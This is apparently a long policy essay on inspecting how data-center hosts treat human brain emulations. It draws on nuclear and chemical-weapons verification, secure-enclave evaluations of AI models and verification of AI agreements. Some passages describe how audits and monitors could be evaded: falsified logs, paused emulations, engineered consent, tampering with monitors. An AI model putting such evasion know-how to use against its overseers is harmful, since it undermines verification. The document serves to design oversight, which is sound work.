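Suppose auditors counted 1,000 emulations at a data center last year, and the host has since recorded 400 new copies and 150 deletions. The book inventory is now 1,250. If the auditors find only 1,180, the host must explain what happened to the other 70. The auditors can find this discrepancy without reading any emulation's memories.

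The method is weaker for emulations than for uranium because a host can create and delete emulations at will. If it made 500 copies at 9 a.m., deleted them at 5 p.m. and recorded neither event, the book inventory and the physical count would still agree. Emma's owners used short-lived copies in much this way. Auditors would need records that the machines made at the time and the host couldn't edit afterward.

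Auditors would also need to know the speed-up, or how much faster than a human the emulations run. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman tentatively suggest that the amount of experience grows with the number of copies, how long they run and how fast. If they are right, 200 copies running for 10 hours at 50 times human speed would together experience 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years. An auditor who didn't know the speed-up would record 2,000 hours.

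A host might well object to revealing how fast and for how many hours its emulations run. Linssen and Koene expect speed to be one of the most obvious things for operators to compete on, and a rival could infer from running hours how much business the host has. But these are ordinary commercial secrets that wouldn't help anyone build an emulation, and an inspectorate could protect them with confidentiality rules like the OPCW's.

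A complete record of events would show much of Emma's mistreatment, including the memory erasures, the constant resets and the disposable copies. But it would often lack the reasons for those events. For example, an emulation in despair might ask its host to end its life and destroy the backups, which Linssen and Koene compare to euthanasia. The list of events would look the same if the host had deleted a worker it no longer needed.

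### Conditions

Auditors would have to know something about the emulation's circumstances to judge the reason, and some of these are easy to check. A task schedule can show that an emulation had no work for eight hours, and a call log can show that it spoke to three friends, without revealing what anyone said.

But the schedule won't show whether the emulation spent its time off in a pleasant garden or an empty white room. Auditors would need the settings of its virtual surroundings to find that out. The list of calls also won't show whether the friends were real. In Bradley and Saad's scenario, Emma's owners repeatedly trick her into thinking that she has escaped into the real world. To detect a deception like this, an auditor would have to compare what the emulation believes with what is true, which would require reading its conversations or asking it.

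Consent may be the hardest condition to check. A host could restore the same emulation a thousand times, phrase the request differently each time, delete every copy that refused and keep the one that agreed. The host's file would then contain a single, apparently sincere "yes". An auditor could catch this only with a reliable record of the other 999 copies, so checking consent also requires checking which copies were run and deleted.

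Bostrom and Shulman hold that nobody should make an AI work without its informed consent if it can give it, but they add that consent is "not reliably sufficient" to protect even AIs as capable as adult humans. A host could engineer the consent, or an unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous underclass. Emma's training leaves her with values that her owners chose but that feel authentic to her, so even her sincere consent might not be enough. To learn how she came to agree, auditors would need the history of changes to her mind, which would also reveal how the firm trains its emulations.

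A host that kept separate records of work, surroundings and training could show auditors most of the emulations' conditions without revealing its core software. Customers' files are harder to keep secret. An emulation could work reasonable hours but spend all of them reviewing videos of violence, and auditors might have to see some of the files to tell whether the work was distressing.

### Could anyone measure an emulation's distress?

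No one can at present separate evidence of mistreatment from a firm's secrets, but Sandberg advises acting without waiting for a measurement of an emulation's mental properties. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people treat virtual animals. As quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, Sandberg recommends assuming that any emulation could have the same mental properties as its original, and treating it accordingly.

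Sandberg told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that people would probably never agree on whether software can suffer, and that there would be "no easy way to prove it". Sandberg therefore favored a "better safe than sorry" policy. For an emulated animal, this might mean providing virtual painkillers or leaving out the parts of the brain that produce pain. Sandberg would give human emulations the same benefit of the doubt.

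If pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, then so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse, and an auditor has to establish only that somebody pinched it. This analogy replaces a rule about pain with a rule about conditions, which auditors can check without reading the emulation's mind.

But the analogy is least reliable for defective emulations, which may be the most likely to suffer by accident. A faithful copy of a person probably feels much as that person would in a comfortable virtual office, but a copy simulated with too long a timestep might feel dreadful there. Early versions of Emma are in states that resemble dreaming or psychosis, regardless of their surroundings.

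Inspectors could ask human emulations whether they are suffering. Sandberg thinks the answers would be the first really relevant evidence on whether software can suffer, but the host could tamper with those answers.

Auditors could also compare what an emulation says with what it does. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) tried this on AI models. The researchers asked models what they preferred, then let them choose between alternatives in a virtual environment they could move around. Their choices generally matched their stated preferences well. The researchers also gave the models a questionnaire on six aspects of well-being, such as autonomy and purpose in life, and checked whether rewording it changed the answers.

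Language models aren't emulations, and a language model could describe a fulfilling life simply because its training data contains many such descriptions. The method might work better on an emulation, since psychologists developed these questionnaires for people and an emulation would have a human brain's structure. If an emulation praised its job but left the virtual office whenever the door was open, an auditor would have good reason to investigate. Still, the study acknowledges that welfare is hard to measure even in humans, despite decades of research.

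*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that if AI systems have welfare-like states, these will affect behavior, whether or not the systems matter morally. If so, auditors could look for distress through its effects, such as avoidance or unusual errors. But a host would have a commercial reason to remove those effects, and might do so without removing the distress. The same paper notes that many safety tests work by deceiving a model about its situation. A welfare auditor who tested emulations this way would be deceiving them, as Emma's owners deceived her.

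In one respect an emulation would be easier to study than a living person, because its software could record every neuron. *The Mousing Problem*, a paper from March 2026, goes much further and claims that Eon Systems' virtual fly moves digital suffering "from philosophy to empirical measurement", citing experiments on genetically modified mice. The paper puts far too much weight on the fly, since Eon's model largely lacks internal states such as hunger, let alone anything recognizable as suffering.

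A complete recording is also of limited use to someone who can't interpret it. According to Linssen and Koene, researchers can't yet decode neural firing in general. They want standard tests of how closely an emulation matches its original, from patterns of firing to memory and language, but researchers haven't agreed which tests are necessary or what score is good enough. They also suggest running a model with different settings and comparing the results. An auditor could halve the simulation's timestep and see whether signs of distress disappeared, but this would require the host's software, twice the computing and a second copy of someone who may already be suffering.

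Experts disagree about what a welfare audit should measure. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, some respondents thought that goals or preferences could give a system welfare without subjective experience, while others thought that only experience counts. For human emulations, this affects what a standard should forbid. An emulation that wakes up happy every day, falsely believing it has just been on vacation, may be doing well if only experience matters. But if preferences matter too, the host is probably wronging it, because most people would want to know the truth.

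### What a mistake would cost

Any test of distress will sometimes be wrong. A false alarm could make an honest host lose customers, and might expose its software to auditors who didn't need to see it. It could also hurt the emulation, because auditors would have read its private thoughts unnecessarily, and a nervous host might alter a healthy mind to stop the alarm.

When an audit misses a mistreated emulation, the mistreatment continues, and copying and speed multiply the harm. If auditors overlooked 1,000 mistreated emulations running at 100 times human speed and came back a year later, those emulations would have endured another 100,000 subjective years between them. The host could meanwhile show customers a clean report, so a failed audit might be worse than no audit.

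Suppose a host runs 10,000 emulations, of which 100 are in serious distress. A test detects 90% of those 100 but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag 90 emulations that are in serious distress and 495 that are not, so about 85% of its alarms will be false.

Following up every alarm is still worthwhile if missing one distressed emulation is more than five and a half times as bad as one needless follow-up. That is surely true if the follow-up is a private conversation and a day off, but much less clear if it means letting outsiders inspect the emulation's mind and the firm's source code. Auditors should therefore start with gentle, reversible steps and keep the alarm confidential until they have better evidence.

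This assumes that the auditors are competent and mean well. Chomanski doubts child protection services partly because studies found no effect of mandatory reporting and investigations on children's well-being. An inspectorate with a similar record would do all the harm of false alarms and catch little of the mistreatment that would otherwise be missed.

### Applying the treaty rules

A treaty on emulations could adapt the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule to let a host protect any confidential information unrelated to the welfare of emulations. An auditor could argue that the timestep, the numerical precision and the method for filling in missing values all affect welfare, so the host may hide none of them. The host could reply that its software is general-purpose machinery, no more related to mistreatment than an office building is to bullying, and hide all of it. Neither reading is absurd,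 and the rule gives no way to choose between them.

Chemical inspectors can often avoid disputes over what they may examine because the Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals by name, and they can test a sample for those alone. Nobody has a similar list of the neural patterns that amount to distress. Negotiators could instead let auditors check only listed items, such as the number of emulations running and the conditions they run under. This would protect the firm's software very well, but it would also prevent auditors from investigating any suffering that the software caused.

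The Convention also bars inspectors from keeping material that turns out to be irrelevant. This is harmless when the material is a solvent. But if auditors ran a copy of an emulation to examine it and found it irrelevant, the same rule would require them to delete the copy, which would be a person.

The IAEA's rule works better. If the test is whether auditors can give credible assurance, nobody has to decide whether a piece of information concerns welfare or trade secrets, since it can concern both. Auditors do whatever is needed to give that assurance, and the host can protect the rest. The Additional Protocol also requires the IAEA to guard any industrial secrets its staff learn, so its drafters evidently expected them to learn some.

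But "credible assurance" means little until people agree on what they want to rule out and how sure they need to be. Nuclear negotiators had the advantage of a measurable material. The standard safeguards agreement defines an "effective kilogram", which for uranium enriched to 1% or more is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. Ten kilograms enriched to 20% count as 0.4 effective kilograms, and ten enriched to 90% count as 8.1. The formula is crude, but even hostile governments will get the same answer from it.

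A welfare treaty could set comparable targets for conditions. It might require a 95% chance of detecting mistreatment if 1% of a large population of emulations were mistreated. Auditors would have to examine 299 emulations chosen at random, assuming they recognized mistreatment whenever they saw it. That assumption is currently unrealistic when mistreatment has to be judged from an emulation's inner states.

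The Protocol lets inspectors use "objective measures" beyond the methods it names, but only after someone has demonstrated that they are technically feasible and the IAEA's Board has agreed to them. An emulation inspectorate could follow the same rule. Counting emulations could probably qualify fairly soon after emulations existed, and tests of distress could be added if researchers ever showed that they worked. Until then, the inspectorate should say plainly that its assurance covers how hosts treat emulations, not how the emulations feel.

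### Privacy from the inspectors

Emulations would object to even a perfect test of distress, because an inspector with a good motive is still an outsider intruding on their privacy. Linssen and Koene call for laws to protect that privacy by extending existing proposals for "neurorights", which would protect people from technology that reads their thoughts.

Emulations could also have a financial reason for secrecy. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a set of copies might earn its income from the intellectual property it embodies. If a skilled engineer's emulation leaked during an audit, the stolen copies could compete with it for the same work at lower prices, and would themselves be victims of something like kidnapping.

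Bostrom and Shulman argue that society must be able to monitor privately owned computers to prevent hidden abuse. They would allow some monitoring of private thought, in case a powerful AI created conscious beings in its own mind and abused them. That risk is remote for an emulation with ordinary human abilities, so it is a poor reason to monitor the thoughts of emulated office workers.

Asking an emulation for permission to read its mind would resolve the privacy problem only if the emulation were free to answer, and auditors are there because it might not be. An abusive host could train its victims to refuse, and auditors could not tell whether an emulation refused out of fear or because it wanted privacy. If auditors examined only volunteers, a host could mistreat 100 emulations out of 10,000, make sure those 100 declined, and pass the audit with no mistreatment found.

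Copies complicate consent further because they share all memories from before they were copied. If one of a thousand copies agrees to be examined, it reveals memories that belong to the other 999 too.

People could give some of the consent in advance. Chomanski suggests that, if emulation preserves a person's identity, people could sign up with a protection agency before their scan. They could also state then what auditors may read and when, since no host would control them yet. But someone might feel differently after 50 years as an emulation. Emma's case would be harder still, because her owners built her from scans of thousands of volunteers, none of whom could consent for her.

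A workable compromise would make consent requirements stricter the more auditors have to read. Auditors could count emulations and check events without asking, since this reveals almost nothing about the emulations' thoughts. They would need permission to read conversations. To examine a mind directly, they would need either the emulation's consent or strong evidence of abuse from the other checks. They should also record every refusal. If 3% of emulations refused at most data centers and 60% refused at one, auditors would learn something important about that host without examining any minds.

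## Can inspectors check treatment without reading a firm's software?

Inspectors could check whether a firm follows many rules about treatment without reading its software, if the firm keeps honest records and a computer can apply the rules. Two technologies make this plausible. An information barrier measures something secret and reveals only whether it meets an agreed criterion. A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer where two parties can combine their secrets without showing them to each other. Engineers have tried information barriers on radioactive material and enclaves on language models, but no one has built a version of either for checking welfare, so any account of how one would work is speculative.

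### Managed access in a data center

The seven protective measures in the Chemical Weapons Convention would work very unevenly in a data center.

| Measure in the Convention | Nearest equivalent for a host | Effect on a welfare audit |
|---|---|---|
| Removing sensitive papers | Moving customers' files out of reach | Small, unless the host moves its logs too |
| Shrouding displays, stores and equipment | Covering labels, wiring and cooling systems | Small, since auditors can still count cabinets |
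| Shrouding computers | Hiding the machines that run emulations | Hides what the auditors came to inspect |
| Logging off computers | Closing consoles, or pausing the emulations | The same, and nobody can interview a paused emulation |
| Limiting sample analysis | A program that answers only yes or no | Depends on the criterion and the data |
| Random selective access | Auditors draw emulations at random from a full list | Works if the host can't change anything after the draw |
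| Admitting a single inspector | One auditor reads sensitive code on site | Works, but relies on one person's judgment |

Inspectors can still examine the tanks, pipes and drums in a chemical plant whose computers are covered, but a data center contains little besides computers. A host that applied the Convention's list literally could show auditors a hall of shrouded cabinets and blank screens. It could also pause every emulation it had mistreated and resume them after the auditors left, and the emulations might not notice the gap. A welfare treaty should therefore not allow these two measures for machines that run emulations or keep records about them. Hosts would want something in return, and the obvious offer is a yes-or-no test.

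Random selection needs some adapting because an emulation, unlike a bunker, could be changed before inspectors reach it. A host could restore a miserable emulation to a happier saved state between the draw and the interview. To prevent this, the host could submit a hash of each emulation's saved states and logs every day. A hash is a short code, computed from a file, that reveals practically nothing about the file's contents but changes if anyone alters them. Auditors would draw their sample and check that the files still matched their hashes. The host could still falsify a log before submitting its hash, so frequent submissions matter.

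The single-inspector rule closely resembles existing proposals for auditing AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting only part of an audit team see certain information, on the company's premises and under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement. Under such an arrangement, one neuroscientist could, for example, look up a host's timestep and report only whether it was too long.

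### A device with two lights

Britain and Norway have worked on a version of this problem in which the secret is the design of a nuclear warhead. To confirm that a country is dismantling a warhead, an inspector needs to know what is in a sealed container. But a country with nuclear weapons would breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty if it let an inspector from a country without them study the design.

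The British and Norwegian governments began working together in 2007. The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2010) describes their first information barrier, a radiation detector connected to a small electronic unit. The detector records the energies of the gamma rays coming from a container, and the unit compares them with those of the material the host has declared. The unit shows a green light if the material is there and a red light if it is absent or there is too little of it, then deletes the measurements.

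In June 2009 Britain and Norway tried it in a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. The countries swapped roles, so Norwegians played the nuclear power "Torland" and Britons played inspectors from "Luvania". The hosts took several days to dismantle a fake bomb containing radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. The inspectors used the barrier four times on the container that was supposed to hold the cobalt, and the light was green each time. They checked the other containers with ordinary radiation detectors to make sure nobody had removed material.

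They also had to seal doors and containers with seals supplied by the host. To stop the host from swapping a seal, they covered it with glitter in glue, photographed the random pattern, and compared photographs later. This is a physical counterpart of a file's fingerprint. (Some of the seals peeled off the painted walls.)

The exercise also exposed a problem with shrouding. The hosts covered tools they needed for the dismantling, so the inspectors could neither see nor seal them, and the covers could have hidden a container for smuggling material out. A shrouded computer that keeps running during an audit would raise the same suspicion.

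The later version of the barrier measured real plutonium and checked whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeded an agreed threshold, according to *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015). The threshold need not be secret, even if the exact composition of a warhead's plutonium is. The Initiative's team tested the device on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved its accuracy, and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognized standard samples.

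Each side had good reason to distrust a device that the other had built. A host could rig the light to turn green every time, and an inspector could hide a recorder inside. The two countries dealt with this in several ways:

- They agreed on a joint design, and each built a prototype.
- They used simple, commercially available parts, which made unauthorized changes easier to find.
- Before a measurement, inspectors could ask the host to swap any module, and then examine modules thoroughly for alterations.
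- Afterward, inspectors could examine every module except the one that had processed the secret data.
- They wrote the later software in two programming languages, one much closer to the machine's own code, to find out which was easier to check.

Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo observed the project for the independent organization VERTIC. In *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, they explain that a country without nuclear weapons could trust the readings only if it took a direct part in designing, making and certifying the device. By the same reasoning, an inspectorate shouldn't accept a finished welfare monitor from a host, whatever assurances the host gives.

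Nobody tried to cheat in these exercises, as Cliff and colleagues note, and in 2009 the inspectors did not check the equipment that the host supplied. In 2015 the two governments still called the barrier a research tool. In a 2010 exercise at a British nuclear weapons establishment, the hosts would not discuss how the container was built or give the inspectors plans of the facility. The inspectors couldn't judge whether someone might fool the detector, so they never settled on a strategy for using it. Even a single bit of information from a device is hard to interpret without knowing a fair amount about the device's surroundings.

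### What a welfare version would compute

A welfare barrier could be a program that reads the host's logs. Suppose a standard requires that emulations rest for at least a third of the hours they experience. The program would calculate the share of the past 90 subjective days that each registered emulation had spent resting. It would show green if every share was at least one third and no records were missing. Auditors would not learn what the emulations worked on, how fast they ran or who the customers were.

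With 10,000 emulations, a single light would be too crude, because one missing entry would turn it red. The program could instead report how many emulations fell short, or identify them by temporary numbers so auditors could follow up.

But each extra answer reveals something. If auditors could choose the threshold, ten yes-or-no questions could identify an emulation's speed-up among 1,024 possible values, since each answer halves the range. The treaty should therefore fix the thresholds beforehand and limit the number of questions. The British and Norwegian teams similarly warned hosts that individually harmless answers can become sensitive when combined.

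Member states would have to agree on the criterion, preferably after hearing from hosts, neuroscientists and people who could speak for emulations. If the host and the auditors settled it during the audit instead, the host could hold out for a lenient rule. The British and Norwegian exercises suggest that improvised arrangements also tend to produce heavy restrictions, because hosts are cautious when they don't know what they might reveal.

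A host would also have to declare enough information for the program to check. The 2009 barrier could not test for a minimum mass of plutonium because the host had not declared any mass. A program for checking emulations' rest would likewise be useless unless hosts had to record rest hours and everyone agreed on what counted as rest.

The program would then need testing on cases with known answers, as the barrier did. For a rule about rest, auditors can easily do this by inventing logs, planting some breaches and checking whether the program finds them. Testing a program that detects distress would require emulations known to be suffering. Someone would have to create them, or find them and leave them suffering long enough to take measurements, and a decent standard would forbid both. This seems a deeper obstacle than any shortage of computing power.

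### How a test runs inside an enclave

A jointly built box is a good way to examine a container. For files, a secure enclave is more practical. Its hardware encrypts the data in memory so that even the computer's owner should be unable to read them. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a procedure for testing AI models, which could be adapted to a welfare audit roughly as follows:

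1. The host gives the auditors invented logs in the same format as the real ones, and the auditors write their program with these.
2. Both sides read the program and approve it, together with rules on what may leave the enclave and who may receive it.
3. The enclave's hardware uses a built-in key to sign a record of the software it has loaded, from the startup code to the application. A separate service checks the signature. This step, called attestation, lets both sides confirm that the enclave is running what they approved.
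4. The host sends its real logs in encrypted form. The auditors send their own secret inputs, such as the emulations and dates they want to check.
5. The program runs, the agreed people receive the signed result, and the enclave erases everything else and shuts down.

In this procedure, the host has to read the auditors' code to be sure that the "result" isn't a copy of the host's files. The auditors can still keep their plans private by putting them in the encrypted inputs. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people can't fully trust an evaluation if the evaluators have no privacy of their own. The danger of the host learning the auditors' plans would be greater with emulations. A host that knew the interview questions could rehearse an emulation, restore it, and rehearse it again until it gave the right answers with no memory of the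 practice.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a signed record that includes fingerprints of the model and the code, and ties the result to an approved version of the audit. Users could later check that the model they were using was the one that passed. A welfare certificate could also include fingerprints of the logs, so that a host couldn't pass with one set of records and keep another.

Trask and colleagues ran a small trial in 2024 with the AI company Anthropic and the British government's AI Safety Institute. In place of real secrets, they used GPT-2, an old public language model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest writing and approving the test. The trial did not hide the model's architecture,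 which a real host would want to protect.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial with real secrets on both sides. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare it to an exam whose questions the student mustn't see in advance. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, and two organizations tested it:

- The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unreleased questions from AILuminate, a safety test owned by the benchmarking group MLCommons.
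- The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own private questions, which tried to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither tester could see the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), and Google could not see the questions or the answers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) adds that AVERI alone decrypted and graded its run. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the technical paper, describes the trial as apparently the first to protect both one organization's advanced proprietary model and another's closed test. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on such evaluations, partly to inform voluntary standards.

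This is the best evidence so far that a company will let outsiders test a valuable secret that they can't read. It is weaker evidence that the method would work with a hostile host, because the enclave was in Google's own cloud. Trask and colleagues argue that nobody needs to trust the cloud provider, because the hardware signs a report of what it is running, but everyone still has to trust the hardware and whoever checks the signature. Researchers have broken earlier enclaves, for example by inducing faults or by inferring secrets from side effects such as timing. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced government.

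Another difficulty is that an emulation would probably need many chips, and Trask and colleagues caution that large clusters of enclaves could leak secrets through the timing of messages between chips. Running an emulation in enclaves also raises an ethical problem, because the last step of the procedure would erase any copy that the auditors had run. Enclaves therefore look much more suitable for auditing an emulation's records than for auditing the emulation itself.

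### Counting chips and watching doors

Testing the host's records can't reveal emulations that the records leave out. Researchers studying how countries might verify agreements on AI face a similar problem with secret training of AI models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this problem into checking that declared computing is what its owner claims and checking that there is no undeclared computing in known or hidden data centers.

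Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of evidence. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think the human layers could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that governments could probably get around the technical ones until there is substantial further research.

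*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. The table combines some of these ratings with other researchers' judgments and adds what each check might show about emulations.

| Check | Readiness for AI agreements | What it would show about emulations |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Possible immediately, given access (Scher and Thiergart) | How much hardware there is, and whether any has left |
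| Cloud providers' billing records | Currently deployable (Ansari) | How many chips ran, and for how long |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough estimates (Ansari) | Roughly how much computing took place |
| Identifying programs from their use of power, network and chips | Currently deployable if the operator cooperates, near-term if it doesn't (Ansari) | Perhaps that a program resembles an emulation |
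| Meters built into chips | Requires research and development (Ansari) | How many operations each chip performed |
| Re-running a sample of declared work | Difficult, since it needs a data center that both sides trust (Scher and Thiergart) | Whether the logs match what happened |
| Staff interviews and whistleblowers | Fairly ready, but of uncertain effectiveness (Baker and colleagues) | Treatment, as people describe it |

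Chip counts, cameras, bills, power readings and meters show that hardware is running, and how hard, but not how a host treats its emulations. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion about AI in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. They find that inspectors who visit a data center can assess its size, but would probably need activity logs from the chips to detect forbidden training. Inspectors have to get evidence of treatment from interviews or from records of what the hardware was doing.

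Identifying programs from the outside might avoid this problem. Ansari reports that classifiers have recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against operators who disguise their work, and a classifier for emulations would have no real examples to train on.

The most direct way to check a host's logs would be to re-run a sample of the computations they record. This is harmless for an ordinary program, but it would also be the most troubling check for an emulation, because it makes a copy live through the same hours again. If 1,000 emulations each experienced a year and auditors re-ran 1% of that time, they would create ten years of new experience, some of it perhaps abusive. Auditors should probably re-run only very short stretches, if any.

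Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting how much data can flow into and out of a group of chips, so that the chips can handle text but can't help train a large model. This would transfer better to emulations. At 100 megabits per second, a 191-terabyte emulation would take about six months to leave a building, while its conversations would pass easily. Together with cameras at the doors, the limit would make it hard to move emulations out before an inspection, but it wouldn't stop a host from deleting them.

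### How sure could auditors be?

Brundage and colleagues sort audits of AI companies into four assurance levels by how much confidence each audit justifies. Their readiness estimates date from January 2026.

| Level | Length and access | What auditors could still miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months, with outside access to a system and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment, or practice that differs from the documents | Achievable |
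| 2. Moderate | Months, with partial access to internals, sample logs and staff interviews | Long-running concealment, or problems in areas they didn't sample | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3. High | Years, with full access and extensive monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitors | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| 4. Very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

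They estimated, very roughly, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit at least $1 million. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year.

They called level 4 "infeasible today". It is meant to hold up even if a rich and determined company cheats at every opportunity, which makes it comparable to verifying an arms treaty. Auditors would need tamper-evident logs throughout the company's infrastructure and software mathematically proven to work as specified. They would also have to take some chips apart to look for tampering. Several teams would work separately, so that corrupting one wouldn't be enough to defeat the audit. Much of the necessary technology was not ready. Ansari also found that the mechanisms most useful for verifying treaties were the least mature. Meters built into chips, for example, might take 18 months to four years to develop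 and another four years to become widespread.

A welfare inspectorate could be useful before reaching level 4. Auditors at level 2 assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, but they can detect negligence. They might well catch a host that had harmed its emulations by choosing cheap settings and never checking the consequences. They probably wouldn't catch Emma's owners, who deceived her systematically and would presumably be willing to deceive an auditor.

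### Is a yes-or-no answer worth having?

The main objection to all these methods is that a yes-or-no answer is only as reliable as the criterion and data behind it. For the British and Norwegian teams, four green lights showed that the container held the right radioactive material, but not that the material had come from a bomb. The teams called this the "initialization problem" and did not solve it. The inspectors had asked to measure the bomb outside its container, which would have helped. The hosts refused because they suspected a ploy to get a longer look at the bomb's shape, and the inspectors admitted that this was part of their reason for asking.

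A dishonest host could exploit the same gap by submitting accurate logs for 1,000 well-treated emulations and none for the rest, or by recording an hour of solitary confinement as "rest". The enclave would still run the approved program correctly and sign the result. Inspectors could use the signature to confirm how the answer was calculated, but not whether the logs were true.

One reply is that auditors can make false data hard to sustain by checking them against other evidence. Suppose a data center has 14,000 chips and each emulation needs 14. If tamper-resistant logs show 920 emulations running around the clock, they account for 12,880 chips. The other 1,120 could run 80 unregistered emulations, or 160 if the host doubled the timestep and so halved the computing each one needed. The host might say that those chips were idle, and a power meter could test this. The UK-Norway Initiative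 similarly argues that elements of verification that may be weak alone can together leave the host's declaration as the only plausible explanation.

This reply is persuasive about large frauds, because hiding 80 emulations would require consistent lies about chips, power and staff. It is much less persuasive about the hour of confinement recorded as rest, which uses the same hardware as real rest and might leave no discrepancy. Auditors would have to hear about it from the emulation or an employee.

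Cross-checking also cannot fix a bad criterion. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect verification of a technical rule would not show that the rule achieves its purpose. For example, a host could comply with a rule that gives every emulation a third of its hours off, yet make those hours dull and lonely. Defenders of yes-or-no tests can answer that the criterion, unlike the data, can be public, so outsiders can criticize it and governments can revise it. Auditors could also vary which records they examine and keep their choice secret inside the enclave.

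These answers work reasonably well for rules about hours, copies and deletions, where people can at least see what a rule leaves out. For distress, hiding the raw readings could make a poor test worse, because an auditor who saw only a green light would miss problems that the readings might have revealed. A red light should therefore entitle auditors to look more closely, but a green light should never cancel their right to interview emulations chosen at random.

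## How would an inspection of one data center run, hour by hour?

In this invented example, a host runs a registered data center called Millbrook, with 2,000 racks of computers. Each rack runs one emulation at 1,000 times human speed. A treaty entitles emulations to a third of their hours off, which they get on all but 20 racks, where they never stop working. Another government suspects this and requests an inspection. The inspection rules copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's deadlines but apply its provisions about vehicles to data.

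Millbrook's speed of 1,000 times human comes from Hanson (2016), who expects it to be typical in *The Age of Em*. In the chapter *Variations*, he allows for a factor of four in either direction and expects the first emulations to run near human speed. No existing hardware could run Millbrook, which gets its speed from a single rack. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one moderately detailed human emulation would need a cluster comparable to xAI's Colossus, which had 100,000 chips. At lower speeds, the subjective times below shrink in proportion.

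### Five days at the fence

The table assumes that the inspected state uses every hour the Convention allows.

| Event | Hours since notice | What each emulation has lived through since notice |
|---|---|---|
| The state and the host learn which site | 0 | Nothing yet |
| Inspectors land | 12 | 1.4 years |
| Someone must start recording what leaves the site | 24 | 2.7 years |
| Inspectors reach the perimeter | 48 | 5.5 years |
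| Inspectors get in | 120 | 13.7 years |
| Inspection ends | 204 | 23.3 years |
| Final report is due | 924 | 105 years |

At a thousand times human speed, the 108 hours between landing and access last 12.3 years for each emulation, and the 84 hours of inspection last another 9.6. The 20 overworked emulations work a combined 274 years between the notice and the moment inspectors enter the building. Even at ten times human speed, the 108 hours would last 45 days.

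The host might use this time to behave well, since the easiest way to pass an inspection is to give the 20 emulations their hours off as soon as the notice arrives. Whatever the motive, nearly 14 years of decent hours would be a real benefit to them. But auditors who looked only at current conditions would find nothing wrong, so they would need logs from before the notice. If the host submitted a hash of its logs once a day, it could still rewrite the logs of up to 2.7 years of an emulation's experience before the next submission. To limit this to one day of an emulation's experience, Millbrook would have to submit a hash every 86 seconds.

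The IAEA's notice periods would suit emulations better, because an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed experiences 83 days in two hours and about ten days in 15 minutes. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that ordinary safeguards agreements already let the IAEA carry out some routine inspections with no advance notice. But according to the American delegation, "unannounced" had in practice come to mean two hours' notice.

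A resident inspector would need no notice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI, mentions a precedent in the American meat industry, where producers can't slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site. Keeping someone at Millbrook around the clock would be expensive, and resident inspectors might grow too friendly with the host. But at this speed, the emulations would live through more than a year between the notice and the arrival of an inspector 12 hours later.

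### What could leave by cable

Besides watching the gates at Millbrook, inspectors would list every cable that crosses the perimeter, attach a data counter to each, and walk the boundary looking for an undeclared fiber or antenna. If the host encrypts its traffic, the counters would show how much data leaves and where it goes, but not what it is. That could still be enough to detect an emulation being sent out, because an emulation is a very large file.

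Nobody knows how much storage an emulation would need. The smallest estimate here is the earlier figure of 191 terabytes. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses about 1,000 terabytes as a reference value for the brain's memory, but doesn't suggest that this would be enough for an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap from the Future of Humanity Institute gives 8,000 terabytes for a network of spiking neurons and 10,000 for a more detailed model of the neurons' electrical behavior. If an emulation also had to track the chemicals in each cell's metabolism, the figure would rise to a million.

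The times below assume that the site's outside link runs at 400 gigabits per second, a guess for a site this size, and carries no other traffic.

| Size of one emulation | Time to send one | Time to send all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 191 terabytes | 1.1 hours | 21 hours |
| 1,000 terabytes | 5.6 hours | 4.6 days |
| 8,000 terabytes | 44 hours | 37 days |
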